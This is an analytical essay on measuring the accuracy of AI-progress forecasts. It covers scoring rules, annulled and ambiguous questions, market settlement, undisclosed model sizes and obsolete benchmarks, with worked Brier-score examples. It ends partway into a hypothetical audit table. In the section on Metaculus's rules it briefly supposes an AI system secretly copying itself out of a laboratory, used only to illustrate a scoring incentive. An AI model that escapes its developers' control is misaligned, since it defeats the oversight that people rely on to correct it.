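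In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening at the two-week mark. If it doesn't happen then, it won't happen at all, and the question resolves No after 52 weeks. A forecaster says p for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards. If the event happens, the score is (1 − p)². If it doesn't, the bad forecast covers only 2 of the 52 weeks, so the score is (2/52)p². The expected score is

0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p².

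The forecast with the best expected score is p = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.0346) = 74%. Its expected score is 0.026, compared with 0.081 for an honest forecast of 10% (lower is better). Anyone who used the site's scores to find good forecasters would have preferred the one who exaggerated.

Dividing by the full 52 weeks in both cases solves this, as Metaculus does when it counts the days after an early resolution as zero. The two-week forecast then has the same weight whether the answer is Yes or No, and the best choice is 10%. According to Sempere and Lawsen, the company behind Good Judgment Open already knew about the problem and used a proper scoring rule on its internal platform for superforecasters.

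Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading Foretell user on a question about antitrust lawsuits against technology companies. The user expected a Yes to earn a lot of points soon, but a No was probably five years away, and by then "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions". Hoga and Lehmann prefer to ask whether an event will have happened by a fixed date, and to award points only on that date. This removes the advantage of an early Yes, but forecasters may still not care about points they would receive in ten years.

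### From three months to ten years

A good record on three-month forecasts is a reason to trust the same forecasters' next ones on similar questions. It also suggests that they follow the field and use probabilities sensibly, which makes them a better choice for a ten-year question than people with no record. Dillon thinks some reliance on short-term records is probably unavoidable, since few people live long enough to test themselves on many independent ten-year forecasts.

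But a small error over three months can become a large one over ten years. Suppose forecasters think an AI milestone has a 2% chance of happening each quarter, and the true chance is 1.5%. Over 40 quarters, their figure implies a 55% chance, while the true chance is 45%. The quarterly error adds only 0.000025 to the expected Brier score. Detecting that error would take 2,000 to 3,000 independent questions, and the AI studies described above had a few dozen each.

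Errors in ten-year forecasts also tend to be correlated. Dillon gives the example of the pandemic, which would have upset many forecasts made in 2015, whatever their subject. In AI, one unexpected advance could settle dozens of questions, or a long slowdown could leave them all unresolved. Forecasters who answer hundreds of three-month questions over several years have many chances to correct their assumptions, but ten-year forecasts made today may depend on the same few assumptions throughout.

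A reader also can't correct a ten-year AI forecast by lowering its probability to allow for impatience. Impatience makes people expect events too soon, but forecasters have often expected AI progress too late. For example, their median date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 2059, and moving it later would have increased the error.

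## Deciding what to do with annulled and ambiguous questions

Gil notes in *Types of specification problems in forecasting* that ambiguity is a bigger problem over long horizons, because more can go wrong with a question the longer it stays open. Its data source may shut down, or the event may happen in a form that the criteria don't cover. The platform can then annul the question, which leaves a gap in the accuracy record, or choose an answer anyway, which can add a wrong score.

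### Metaculus's rules

On Metaculus, a question can resolve as ambiguous because news reports conflict or the expected data never appeared. Administrators annul a question if its text doesn't cover what happened or if events overturned one of its assumptions. Metaculus scores neither kind. Until April 2023, "ambiguous" was the only label for both, so analysts have to read the older questions to tell them apart.

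Metaculus gives fairness as a main reason for these rules, and compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers reasonably interpret a question differently, any resolution is likely to give one of them a bad score through no fault of their own. The forecasts are also less informative, because the Community Prediction combines answers to two different questions.

Administrators can sometimes avoid annulling a question. They try to replace a defunct data source with an equivalent one, and they may clarify the wording if the question hasn't been open long. For a few especially important questions, Metaculus appoints a Resolution Council, a person or group with authority to decide the answer. Metaculus also demands stronger evidence from anyone who first complains about unclear criteria after a question has closed. This is a sensible precaution because forecasters about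 to get a bad score have the most to gain from a late annulment.

The other reason is that some questions give forecasters an incentive to overstate the chance of a Yes. Suppose a question asks whether an AI system will secretly copy itself out of a laboratory before 2027, without defining what would count as a No. Finding a copy would settle the question as Yes, but no search could show that it never happened, so the only realistic results are Yes and annulment. If the chance of a Yes is b and a forecaster gives a probability of p, the expected contribution to their Brier total is b(1 − p)², which is lowest at p = 100% however small b is. Metaculus says such questions create bad incentives unless administrators annul them. A question writer can prevent the problem by adding that the question resolves No if no credible report appears by the deadline.

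### How markets settle unclear questions

The creator of a Manifold market normally resolves it. According to Manifold's *FAQ*, only moderators and staff can resolve a market as N/A. An N/A resolution cancels the market, returns traders' stakes, and takes back any profit from shares they had already sold. A creator who thinks the answer lies between Yes and No can instead resolve the market to a percentage.

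Manifold tells its moderators to treat N/A as a last resort. When the criteria seem to have been met but their meaning is unclear, moderators should first ask the creator to decide, and can wait a couple of months for an answer. If that fails, three moderators can choose an interpretation, but only if they all agree. Moderators can correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong, but should generally leave a poor but defensible one in place.

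Real-money markets have to pay somebody, so they have more reason to reach a result. On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750, and others have two hours to dispute it. A first dispute leads to a second proposal. If someone disputes that one too, holders of a crypto token called UMA debate the evidence and vote, and the whole process takes four to six days. Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?* lists the voters' options as Yes, No, "too early" and "unknown", which splits the payout 50-50.

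Kalshi leaves the decision to a committee of its board, whose ruling is final. Kalshi's *Position Accountability and Other Rulebook Changes* (2024) also lets the exchange replace a data source, wait for late data, or divide the payout fairly if nobody can determine the outcome. It can divide the payout by settling at the last traded price, according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that in March 2026 Kalshi filed a rule to settle at that price when the main subject of a contract dies.

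Traders get paid under these compromises, but an analyst who treats the payout as the outcome can get a misleading accuracy figure. The table shows the effect on a 70% forecast.

| Settlement | Outcome in the data | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 0.09 |
| No | 0 | 0.49 |
| Split 50-50 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Last price, 70 cents | 0.7 | 0 |

The forecast gets its two best scores in the cases where nobody knows whether it was right. Settling at the last price is the worse of the two, because it scores the market's forecast against itself and so always gives a perfect score. Analysts should treat both kinds of settlement as void.

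A Manifold market that its creator resolved to 75% is different, because someone looked at the evidence and judged that the event had mostly happened. An analyst can treat it as three quarters of a Yes and one quarter of a No. For a forecast p and a resolution of r, the score is

r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p² = (p − r)² + r(1 − r).

When r is 75%, a forecast of 75% scores 0.1875. Scoring it with only (p − r)² would give 0, which is better than a forecaster could expect on an ordinary question with a 75% chance of resolving Yes.

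### How many questions are void

Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%. An expert forecaster checked 100 of their own 1,499 automatically generated questions and found three that should have been void. From this they estimate a rate of 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. The estimate is above 3% because it starts from the assumption that every rate is equally likely, which is equivalent to adding one void and one sound question to the sample (4/102 = 3.9%).

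If the true rate were 8%, a sample of 100 would contain three or fewer void questions about 4% of the time, so the generated questions probably have a lower rate. But they all came due within about three months, while many Metaculus questions run for years, so the comparison doesn't show that the automated system would write clearer ten-year questions.

All three void questions lacked data. A US government shutdown had stopped the collection of figures for one, and the sources allowed by the criteria for the other two didn't publish the necessary data. Under Metaculus's rules, missing information makes a question ambiguous, though its administrators might have found another source.

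Neither rate is for AI questions alone, and the AI records described so far don't provide a good one. Prieto counted 69 unambiguous resolutions among the 111 questions in the AI Progress Tournament, but did not say how many of the other 42 were void and how many were still open. The void share could be anything from zero to 38%. Dillon's study of 259 AI questions gives no count of void questions. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, one of the 11 questions was void because OpenAI had stopped rating the risk it covered. The method Bosse and colleagues used gives an interval of about 2% to 38% for that rate.

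Someone could get a better estimate by counting the void questions in a cohort of AI questions on Metaculus. The count should exclude conditional questions, which ask for the probability of one event given the outcome of another. Metaculus asks these in pairs. One might ask whether a company will release a model if a bill passes, and the other might ask the same if the bill fails. Once the bill's fate is known, Metaculus automatically annuls the question that assumed the wrong outcome. Suppose a site has 100 ordinary questions, 8 of them void, and 50 conditional pairs with no other problems. Counting everything gives 58 void questions out of 200, or 29%, although only 8% of the ordinary questions were void.

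### Void questions about AI

Metaculus never scored the question *When will an AI program be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts?* Administrators annulled it when it had 185 forecasters and a median of August 2032. The result is given only as "Annulled", so anyone who wants a reason has to search the question's 97 comments.

If AI overtakes human forecasters well before 2032, annulling the question will have removed a large error from the forecasters' record. On a related question, Metaculus users gave a 98% chance that an AI system would beat human professionals in a forecasting tournament by 2030. The two forecasts don't contradict each other, because winning one tournament is easier than being better in general.

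RyanBeck (2023), in *When will Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's "advanced AI research team" release*, asked when the pair's new team at Microsoft would release a model or add a feature to an existing one. The question opened on 21 November 2023, just after Microsoft had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead the team. Within days both were back at OpenAI, and on 29 November administrators annulled the question. This annulment is easier to understand, though again the result has no reason attached. Presumably they annulled it because there was no longer a team to ask about.

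If an annulled question has no true answer, there is no missing score to estimate. An analyst should report it among the void questions but leave it out of any calculation of how the forecasters would have done.

It also shows why void rates should be calculated on completed cohorts. The question had been due to close in June 2026, 31 months after administrators annulled it. Suppose a platform opens 100 ten-year questions, and after one year 3 are void and 2 have resolved Yes. The void rate among finished questions is 60%, but only because most of the other 95 haven't had time to finish. As with early answers, the remedy is to wait for the scheduled resolution dates.

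Metaculus does give the reason for a third case, which concerned whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. Facebook already had one when the question opened, but the question's author didn't know, so administrators resolved the question as ambiguous. The current rules seem to call for annulment instead, because the facts were clear and the question's assumption was wrong. A forecaster who had found the existing feature and predicted 99% would have received no credit.

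### When voiding changes the average

Annulled questions do little harm if they resemble the scored ones. The Manifold essay *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, by a user called dreev, suggests that N/A may be the fairest result if the ambiguity was equally likely to arise however the underlying question turned out.

The essay gives the extreme example of a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas, whose creator bets heavily on Yes. If aliens arrive, the creator collects the winnings. If they don't, the creator disputes what "aliens" meant and suggests refunding everyone. The essay addresses creators who could cancel their own markets, and Manifold's present restriction makes this trick harder. The same bias can arise without cheating if a Yes comes with an announcement and a No leaves only an absence of evidence.

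The effect on an honest forecaster can be worked out exactly. Let b be the true chance of a Yes, u the chance that the question becomes void if the event happens, and w the chance that it becomes void if the event doesn't. Only scored questions count, so the forecaster wants to minimize

b(1 − u)(1 − p)² + (1 − b)(1 − w)p².

The best forecast is therefore

p = b(1 − u) / [b(1 − u) + (1 − b)(1 − w)].

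If Yes and No outcomes are equally likely to be voided (u = w), the formula gives b, and voiding gives forecasters no reason to adjust their forecasts. Now suppose b is 20%, every Yes is scored and half of the Nos are voided. The formula then gives 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 33%. Forecasters who expect this will say 33%, and 33% of the scored questions will resolve Yes. Their calibration will look perfect, but anyone who relies on the forecast will think the event is much more likely than it is.

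Forecasters who don't anticipate the voiding and say 20% will look worse than they are, as in the earlier example of selection on the outcome.

Annulling questions can also make forecasters look more accurate than they are. Question writers and forecasters usually follow the same news and share the same assumptions, so when AI develops in an unexpected way, the surprise that forces a question to be annulled may also be one that would have made the forecasts badly wrong. The annulled question about AI forecasters could turn out to be an example.

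Borderline results have a similar effect. Suppose a question asks whether a model will score above 80% on a benchmark, and the model scores 79.6% on one run and 80.3% on another. If the criteria don't say which run counts, the question may be annulled. If the result had looked this close all along, the forecast was probably near 50%, which gives a Brier score of about 0.25 whichever way the question resolves. Leaving out such questions improves the average score whenever the remaining questions average below 0.25.

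These effects can cancel out, and nobody has measured which is larger on AI questions. An analyst can at least compare forecasts on annulled and scored questions at the same stage of each question's life. Leaving out the annulled questions probably makes the published average score too good if most of their forecasts were near 50%, and too bad if most were near 5% and roughly right.

Platforms could also ask forecasters how likely a question is to become void. Gil describes Augur, a decentralized market where traders could buy a contract that paid out if the question was invalid. When that contract's price rose, everyone could see that the wording had a problem. But an old version of Augur also let scammers profit by deliberately writing invalid questions.

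### How far the missing scores could move the average

Even without knowing why questions became void, an analyst can work out how much they could matter. A Brier score always lies between 0 and 1. If a share v of the questions is void and the rest average B, the average over all of them must lie between

(1 − v)B and (1 − v)B + v.

Suppose 8 of 100 binary questions are annulled and the other 92 have an average score of 0.207. The average over all 100 would have been 0.190 (0.92 × 0.207) if the eight annulled forecasts had been perfect, and 0.270 if all eight had been certain and wrong. This is an illustration and not an estimate for AI, because the 0.207 is Metaculus's score on its 64 AI questions, while the 8% is its historical annulment rate for all subjects.

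That range includes 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. But the platform still has the unscored forecasts on void questions, and these narrow the range a lot. A forecast of 20%, for example, can only score 0.04 or 0.64.

| Forecast on the eight void questions | Lowest full average | Highest full average |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.190 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.191 | 0.263 |
| 20% | 0.194 | 0.242 |
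| 50% | 0.210 | 0.210 |

The last row has no range because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever the outcome. Confident forecasts leave the most uncertainty, since they score either very well or very badly.

The upper ends of these ranges are unlikely. To raise the full average to 0.25, the eight void questions would need an average score of 0.74, which would take roughly eight forecasts of 86% on events that didn't happen. If the forecasts on those questions were 20% and calibrated, each would have an expected score of 0.16, and the full average would be 0.203, close to the published 0.207. A void rate of 8% is therefore unlikely to overturn the conclusion that forecasters beat a constant 50% forecast, but it could easily reverse the order of two sets of questions whose scores differ by 0.02.

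Comparisons between forecasters on the same questions are less sensitive to the missing answers. Suppose one forecaster said 20% on all eight void questions and another said 30%. On each question, the first would have scored 0.05 better than the second if the answer was No, and 0.15 worse if it was Yes. Across all 100 questions, the missing answers could improve the first forecaster's average score relative to the second's by at most 0.004, or worsen it by at most 0.012.

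The same approach works for questions with numeric or date answers if they are scored with the CRPS. The analyst computes the score for every possible answer and takes the best and worst. The logarithmic score has no worst value because a forecast can put almost no probability on the answer, so a single void question could in principle lower the average by any amount.

### Forcing an answer

A platform could avoid missing scores by having an arbiter choose an answer to every question. Gil points out that forecasters then have to predict what the arbiter will decide as well as what will happen. This doesn't matter much if the arbiter is trustworthy and the question's intent is obvious. Otherwise, some forecasters may stay away, and the remaining forecasts are partly about the arbiter's decision.

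Resolving questions by their literal text is more predictable, but can produce answers that look absurd. Gil describes a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile that left its airspace by a certain date. The contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. The launch happened, but the department refused to confirm the details for security reasons, so the contract resolved No. A forecast of 90% would have received a Brier score of 0.81 instead of 0.01, where lower is better.

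*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) describes a case that threw forecasters off. A result met the question's technical specifications, but nobody had submitted it to a journal, which the criteria also required. Such a resolution is correct under the rules, but the score then measures how well forecasters predicted publishing habits more than how well they predicted AI progress.

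Other forced answers are mistakes. The automated system built by Bosse and colleagues rarely voids a question. Three copies of an agent running Gemini 3 Pro look up each answer, and if they disagree, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 also decides. The Gemini agents alone would have voided none of the 1,499 questions, partly because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. Opus voided five, but the estimate of 1.1% to 8.4% implies that between 16 and 126 should have been void.

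In the sample of 100, the human expert found four wrong resolutions. The system had recorded one Yes that should have been a No, one No that should have been a Yes, and answers to two questions that should have been voided. It had correctly voided only one of the three questions that should have been voided.

Wrong answers do the most damage to confident forecasts. A forecast of 95% on an event that happens should score 0.0025, but scores 0.9025 if someone records a No. More generally, suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives an event a probability of b, and the recorded answer is wrong with probability e, whatever the true answer. The expected score should be b(1 − b). With the wrong answer it would be 1 − 3b(1 − b), so errors raise the expected score by

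e[1 − 4b(1 − b)] = e(1 − 2b)².

At b = 50% this is zero. At b = 5% and e = 2%, it is 0.016, which raises the expected score from 0.048 to 0.064. So a 2% error rate makes forecasts on easy questions look a third worse but doesn't change the expected score on the hardest ones.

Two reversed answers in 100 would account for about 0.01 of Gemini 3 Pro's average score of 0.134, if its forecasts were calibrated and the mistakes were random. But the mistakes may not have been random, because the same model helped decide the answers. A source that misled Gemini as a forecaster could also mislead it as a judge, which would improve its score. To check, a human could review the 131 questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed and a random sample of those on which they agreed.

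For measuring accuracy, a fallible answer can still be better than none. In the earlier example, eight void questions had forecasts of 20%. If a reviewer who hasn't seen the forecasts judges what most likely happened and is right about six of them, two answers are wrong. Each mistake changes a score by 0.6, so together they move the average over 100 questions by at most 0.012. Without the reviewer's answers, the possible averages spanned a range of 0.048.

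The reviewer's answers don't have to affect anyone's points. Metaculus voids questions mainly to be fair to forecasters, which is a good reason not to score individuals on a question with two reasonable readings. An analyst who wants to know how accurate the forecasts were can still record the most likely answer separately and calculate the average score with and without it. If a question has no true answer, as with the research team that presumably never formed, the reviewer should leave the entry blank.

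## Handling questions that changes in AI made obsolete

A question can also go wrong because AI developed in a way that its writer didn't expect. Developers may stop publishing the measure of progress that the question relies on, or the measure may stop tracking what people care about. Administrators may then void the question, resolve it on its literal wording, or leave it open for years. Questions about the size of AI models include examples of all three.

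### Why forecasters asked about size

A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Around 2020, their number seemed like a natural measure of progress because researchers had found scaling laws, formulas that predict how performance improves with more parameters, data and computing power. Developers also usually published the count, so questions about it were easy to resolve.

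In *Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) studied 237 notable systems and found that model size had doubled about every four months from 2018 to 2022, compared with every 40 months before that. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters. If sizes had kept doubling every four months, GPT-4 would have had over 60 trillion parameters when it came out 34 months later.

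The same data also supported a much lower forecast. Few models had between 20 and 70 billion parameters, and the 27 models above that gap did not get larger over time. Those models had at most about 2 trillion parameters, so a forecaster's answer depended heavily on which trend they chose.

After GPT-4, the largest models shrank for a while. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, roughly a tenth as many as GPT-4. The article suggests that the decline won't last, but anyone who still used size to measure ability would have concluded that AI was getting worse.

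### GPT-4's undisclosed size

One Metaculus question about GPT-4's parameter count drew 110 forecasters, whose median forecast was about 3.6 trillion. OpenAI then released the model without disclosing the number. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites competition and safety as the reasons for giving "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute". Administrators resolved the question as ambiguous.

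They did the same with a second question, Metaculus' *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have*. Its 70 forecasters had a median of 1.77 trillion, with half of their probability between 1.68 and 1.85 trillion, a very narrow range for an unpublished number. Presumably the forecasters had settled on the unofficial figure of 1.8 trillion, which a trader on Manifold later repeated as fact. If that figure is right, the final forecast on this void question was excellent, while the median on the first void question was twice the true value.

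OpenAI didn't disclose how much computation it used to train GPT-4 either, but Metaculus scored one of two questions about it. Tamay (2022), in *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4*, asked for the total number of arithmetic operations. It resolved to 2.1×10²⁵ in October 2023, a figure that must have come from an outside estimate. The crowd had forecast 1.3×10²⁵, too low by a factor of 1.6.

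Barnett (2022), in *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many petaFLOPs will be used*, asked for the same quantity in units of 10¹⁵ operations. That question resolved as ambiguous, with a crowd forecast of 3.9×10²⁴. If the first question's answer was right, this forecast was too low by a factor of 5.4, so the accuracy record includes only the better of the two forecasts. This is only one pair of questions, and the ambiguous one had fewer forecasters (24 against 43), but it shows that a question can be scored even when the number it asks about is undisclosed.

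### What developers disclose now

Many companies have become more secretive since then. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave major AI developers an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about. Part of the drop may come from changes to the criteria and the list of companies, but some companies did stop publishing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

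Open-weight models are easier to measure because anyone can download them and count the parameters. Their training compute is harder to establish. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 open releases or groups of releases and found that only two fully met the standard for reporting the compute used in final training. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases in the same family, disclosure got worse in 11 and better in six.

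In late 2026 the leading closed developers began publishing a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before further training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that OpenAI and then Anthropic released loss curves for successive models, including unreleased ones. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also said that most Claude models released in 2026 had each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, less than people tend to assume. Neither disclosure includes a parameter count. A forecasting platform could now ask about pretraining loss, though developers could stop publishing that too.

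### Outside estimates of size

When developers won't disclose a model's size, outside estimates vary too much for administrators to settle most questions about it. In March 2023, *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* used scaling laws to suggest that GPT-4 had about 17 trillion parameters, but also gave a figure of about 1.1 trillion if GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each piece of text.

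Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried a more direct method. A model needs parameters to store facts, so Li asked models 1,400 factual questions, many about obscure people and places. Li measured how accuracy rose with the size of open-weight models, then used that relationship to estimate the size of closed ones. In the first version of the paper, Li estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters.

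Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis and found two main problems. Li's code replaced negative scores on groups of questions with zero, which made small models look better than they were, and about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. After correcting for these, they estimated GPT-5.5's size at about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They took this as evidence that the method was unreliable rather than as a good estimate. Li later revised the scoring and removed some bad questions, which gave 4.7 trillion, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

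The estimates move so much because accuracy rises slowly with size. In Li's revised analysis, a model with ten times as many parameters answers about 15.9 percentage points more of the questions correctly. An error of d points in measured accuracy therefore multiplies the size estimate by

10^(d/15.9).

An error of five points doubles it. The largest open-weight model in the comparison has 1.6 trillion parameters, so Li also had to extend the line well past the data.

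Li's estimate of Claude Opus's size falls from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes such declines to newer versions refusing more questions rather than to the models shrinking.

Suppose a question had asked whether GPT-5.5 has more than 2 trillion parameters. It would resolve Yes under the first estimate, No under the reanalysis, and Yes under the revised estimate. The Brier score of an 80% forecast would go from 0.04 to 0.64 and back to 0.04, although nobody had learned the true size. Outside estimates can still rule out extreme answers, such as 100 trillion parameters, but few useful questions have thresholds that far from the estimates.

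### The 100-trillion-parameter model

In February 2020, Barnett (2020) asked *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?*, using a threshold that many people associated with the human brain. According to AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain*, the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, although this number is uncertain. 203 forecasters answered the question, which resolved Yes on 28 March 2022, almost four years before its deadline.

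The model behind this was almost certainly BaGuaLu, a Chinese system for training very large mixture-of-experts models on a supercomputer. The Decoder reported that its developers had trained a model with 1.93 trillion parameters and demonstrated that their software could run one with 174 trillion on the machine. The trained model outperformed a Google model but had only about 2% of the parameters the question required.

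If Barnett wanted to know when a capable AI system would have as many parameters as the brain has synapses, the Yes resolution didn't settle that. It is still useful evidence about supercomputers and may well have been correct under the question's wording. The final Community Prediction of 90% gets a Brier score of 0.01, but most of that confidence could have come from news of BaGuaLu, so the score is weak evidence of what people expected in 2020.

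A narrower version followed in January 2023. Metaculus' *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023) required a model that uses all its parameters for every piece of text, which rules out systems like BaGuaLu. Its forecast was 28% at one point and 15% in late 2025. The answer is probably No, because Li's highest estimate for any closed model has an upper limit of 17.1 trillion parameters, though developers don't disclose enough for anyone to check every model directly. A 15% forecast would score 0.0225 if the question resolves No.

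Manifold's market *An AI model with 100 trillion parameters exists* used the same threshold without the word "dense". One commenter gave the current record as 10 trillion, even though Metaculus had already accepted a larger model. Another asked whether combining 1,400 copies of the open-weight model Llama 2 would count, and was told it would if the total reached 100 trillion. The largest Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, so 1,400 copies would total 98 trillion. The market's probability was once as low as 6%, a forecast that would score 0.88 against Metaculus's Yes resolution but 0.0036 if the Manifold market resolved No.

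### Benchmarks that stopped measuring progress

Metaculus annulled a question about whether a Chinese model would beat GPT-4's few-shot score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In a few-shot test, the model sees a few worked examples before answering. Developers often change how they run a test, so a plausible reason for the annulment is that they no longer reported comparable results.

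The broader question behind the forecasting question, whether Chinese developers would catch up, now has a clear answer. The Chinese model GLM-5 scored 73.7% on Li's factual questions, compared with 68.6% for GPT-4. This is evidence that Chinese developers caught up, but it doesn't show whether one of their models passed the specified MMLU score before the deadline.

MMLU has become less useful for comparing the best models. Li notes that a 2026 model with 7 billion parameters can match a 2023 model ten times its size on the test. A question about whether a new model will beat a 2023 score might still be easy to resolve, but almost any strong one would beat it. Similarly, the two easiest of the seven question groups in Li's own test barely distinguish between leading models.

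The scoring of Li's test changed while people were already using it. The original version subtracted points for wrong answers, and every model scored close to zero on the hardest group. The revised version removed the penalty, and the best models scored about 22% to 28%. If someone had asked in April 2026 for the highest score on that group by the end of the year, the scoring change would have raised the answer sharply even if no new model had come out.

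Researchers can also lose interest in a benchmark. The AI Progress Tournament had a question about One Billion Word, an older test of how well models predict text, in which lower scores are better. Half of the forecast probability lay between 21.16 and 21.54. Someone beat the record a few days before the question closed, and the result was 20.25. As with RE-Bench, forecasters had to guess whether anyone would test a better model.

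### How each outcome affects the record

| What happens to the question | Example | Likely effect on the accuracy record |
|---|---|---|
| Void | GPT-4's parameter count | Removes forecasts that may have been good or bad |
| Resolved on a technicality | The 100-trillion-parameter model | Adds a score for a different event from the one intended |
| Open but no longer informative | GPT-5's parameter count | Adds nothing now, and possibly a void or very easy question later |

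Among the void GPT-4 questions, leaving out the 1.77 trillion forecast may have removed a good score, while leaving out the 3.6 trillion forecast and the lower compute forecast probably removed worse ones. Three questions about one model are too few to show whether the surprises that make questions void usually make the forecasts less accurate too.

Technicalities add a real score, and its direction depends on the wording. If a question asks whether any model in the world will do something, there are many possible ways to get a Yes. Suppose the intended event has a 10% chance of happening, and there is an independent 15% chance that something else satisfies the wording. The probability of Yes is then

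1 − 0.9 × 0.85 = 23.5%.

A forecaster who answers the intended question with 10% adds (0.235 − 0.10)² = 0.018 to their expected Brier score. A set of such questions would make forecasters appear to underestimate progress. But a question that requires a test setup or form of publication that developers no longer use may resolve No even though AI has done what the writer had in mind, which makes forecasters appear to overestimate progress.

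Questions that stay open don't immediately affect the average. Manifold's *Will GPT-5 have over 1 trillion parameters?* was still trading at 93% in May 2026, nine months after GPT-5 came out. Resolving it requires information from OpenAI, Microsoft or people who worked there, possibly through a journalist, and its creator plans to wait until 2030 if necessary. Li's interval for GPT-5 runs from 614 billion to 6.3 trillion parameters, so it can't settle the question. The 93% is hard to interpret because traders also have to consider whether the parameter count will ever become known.

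Some questions about model size will stay open much longer. Metaculus' *If and when this graph is extended to 10^14 parameter models* (2021) concerns the learning curve of a model with 100 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so this model would need about 6×10²⁸ operations. That is 600 times the limit that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. The question is scheduled to resolve in 2050.

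Another long-running question, Metaculus' *How many billions of parameters will the largest machine learning model trained* (2020), asks about the largest model trained before 2030. The median forecast in late 2025 was about 1,000 trillion parameters, over 600 times the size of the largest open-weight model in Li's comparison. The 25th percentile was 190 trillion, just above BaGuaLu's 174 trillion. Forecasters may expect another demonstration like BaGuaLu to count, in which case their forecasts are a poor guide to how large useful models will be.

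An obsolete question that does resolve can also make forecasters look too good. Suppose 20 of 100 questions ask about benchmark scores that every new model easily passes, and the final forecasts give the correct answer 99%. If the other 80 questions have an average Brier score of 0.20, the average for all 100 is about 0.16. Scoring the opening forecasts instead would reduce this effect.

### Do forecasters escape being wrong about a measure?

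When the questions about GPT-4's size were voided, nobody lost points for failing to foresee that OpenAI would keep the number secret. But the forecasts don't show who made that mistake, because the questions had no place to enter the probability that OpenAI would publish the number. Someone who was 95% sure that it wouldn't could still give an honest estimate of the size.

Forecasters sometimes get a bad score for assuming that the trend behind a measure will continue. Metaculus' *How many parameters will the latest version of the Chinese Wu Dao* (2022) asked about a model's size before 2024. The median forecast was 4.43 trillion parameters, but the answer was 1.75 trillion, at the bottom of the question's range. The Community Prediction earned a Baseline score of −27.9, worse than a flat distribution would have earned. The forecasters seem to have expected growth that didn't happen.

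Forecasters can also make ordinary errors on questions about the size of open models. *When will a language model with at least 100B parameters* (isinlor, 2020) asked when developers would release one that companies could use commercially. The crowd expected December 2021, but it happened in June 2022. The record therefore includes some mistakes about growth in model size but omits many about whether anyone will publish the size.

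Platforms could measure those missing mistakes by asking about disclosure separately. Suppose forecasters give an 80% chance that each of ten developers will publish the size of its next model, and only three do. Their average Brier score is

0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.46,

which is much worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% each time. If the platform had asked only for the sizes, it might have voided seven questions and scored good forecasts on the other three. The record would then look excellent, even though the forecasters had badly misjudged which information would be available.

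### Making questions last longer

Some newer questions can be resolved even if developers don't disclose their training compute. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* asks whether anyone will use at least 10²⁷ operations to train a model before June 2027, and accepts either developers' statements or estimates by Epoch AI. Accepting estimates makes annulment less likely, but a mistaken estimate could produce a wrong answer. McCandlish has remarked that people overestimate Anthropic's training compute, so this is a real concern when a model's compute is close to the threshold.

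Manifold's *Weights in largest open-weight AI model before July 2026?* avoids undisclosed sizes by counting only open-weight models. A model must also be "pretty good", which excludes huge but useless ones, such as 100 trillion random numbers that someone uploads to win the bet. But somebody has to judge whether a model meets that standard.

For older questions, an analyst can keep the official resolution and record when and why the measure stopped being useful. They should do this without seeing the forecasts, because it is tempting to call a question obsolete when the forecast was badly wrong. Suppose 100 questions have an average score of 0.18, where lower is better, and ten are arguably obsolete, five scoring 0.64 and five 0.04. Removing only the five that scored 0.64 would improve the average to 0.156, although the analyst had just as much reason to remove the other five.

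## Correcting an accuracy figure and reporting what remains unknown

Applying only one correction to a published accuracy figure can move it further from the right answer. In the invented example below, a platform opened 200 AI questions in early 2024. An auditor examines them in December 2026 and scores the forecast that stood a week after each question opened. The short questions had deadlines within a year, and the long ones had deadlines two to ten years away.

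### An audit of 200 questions

| | Short | Long | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not yet due | 0 | 52 | 52 |
| Overdue | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Void | 6 | 8 | 14 |
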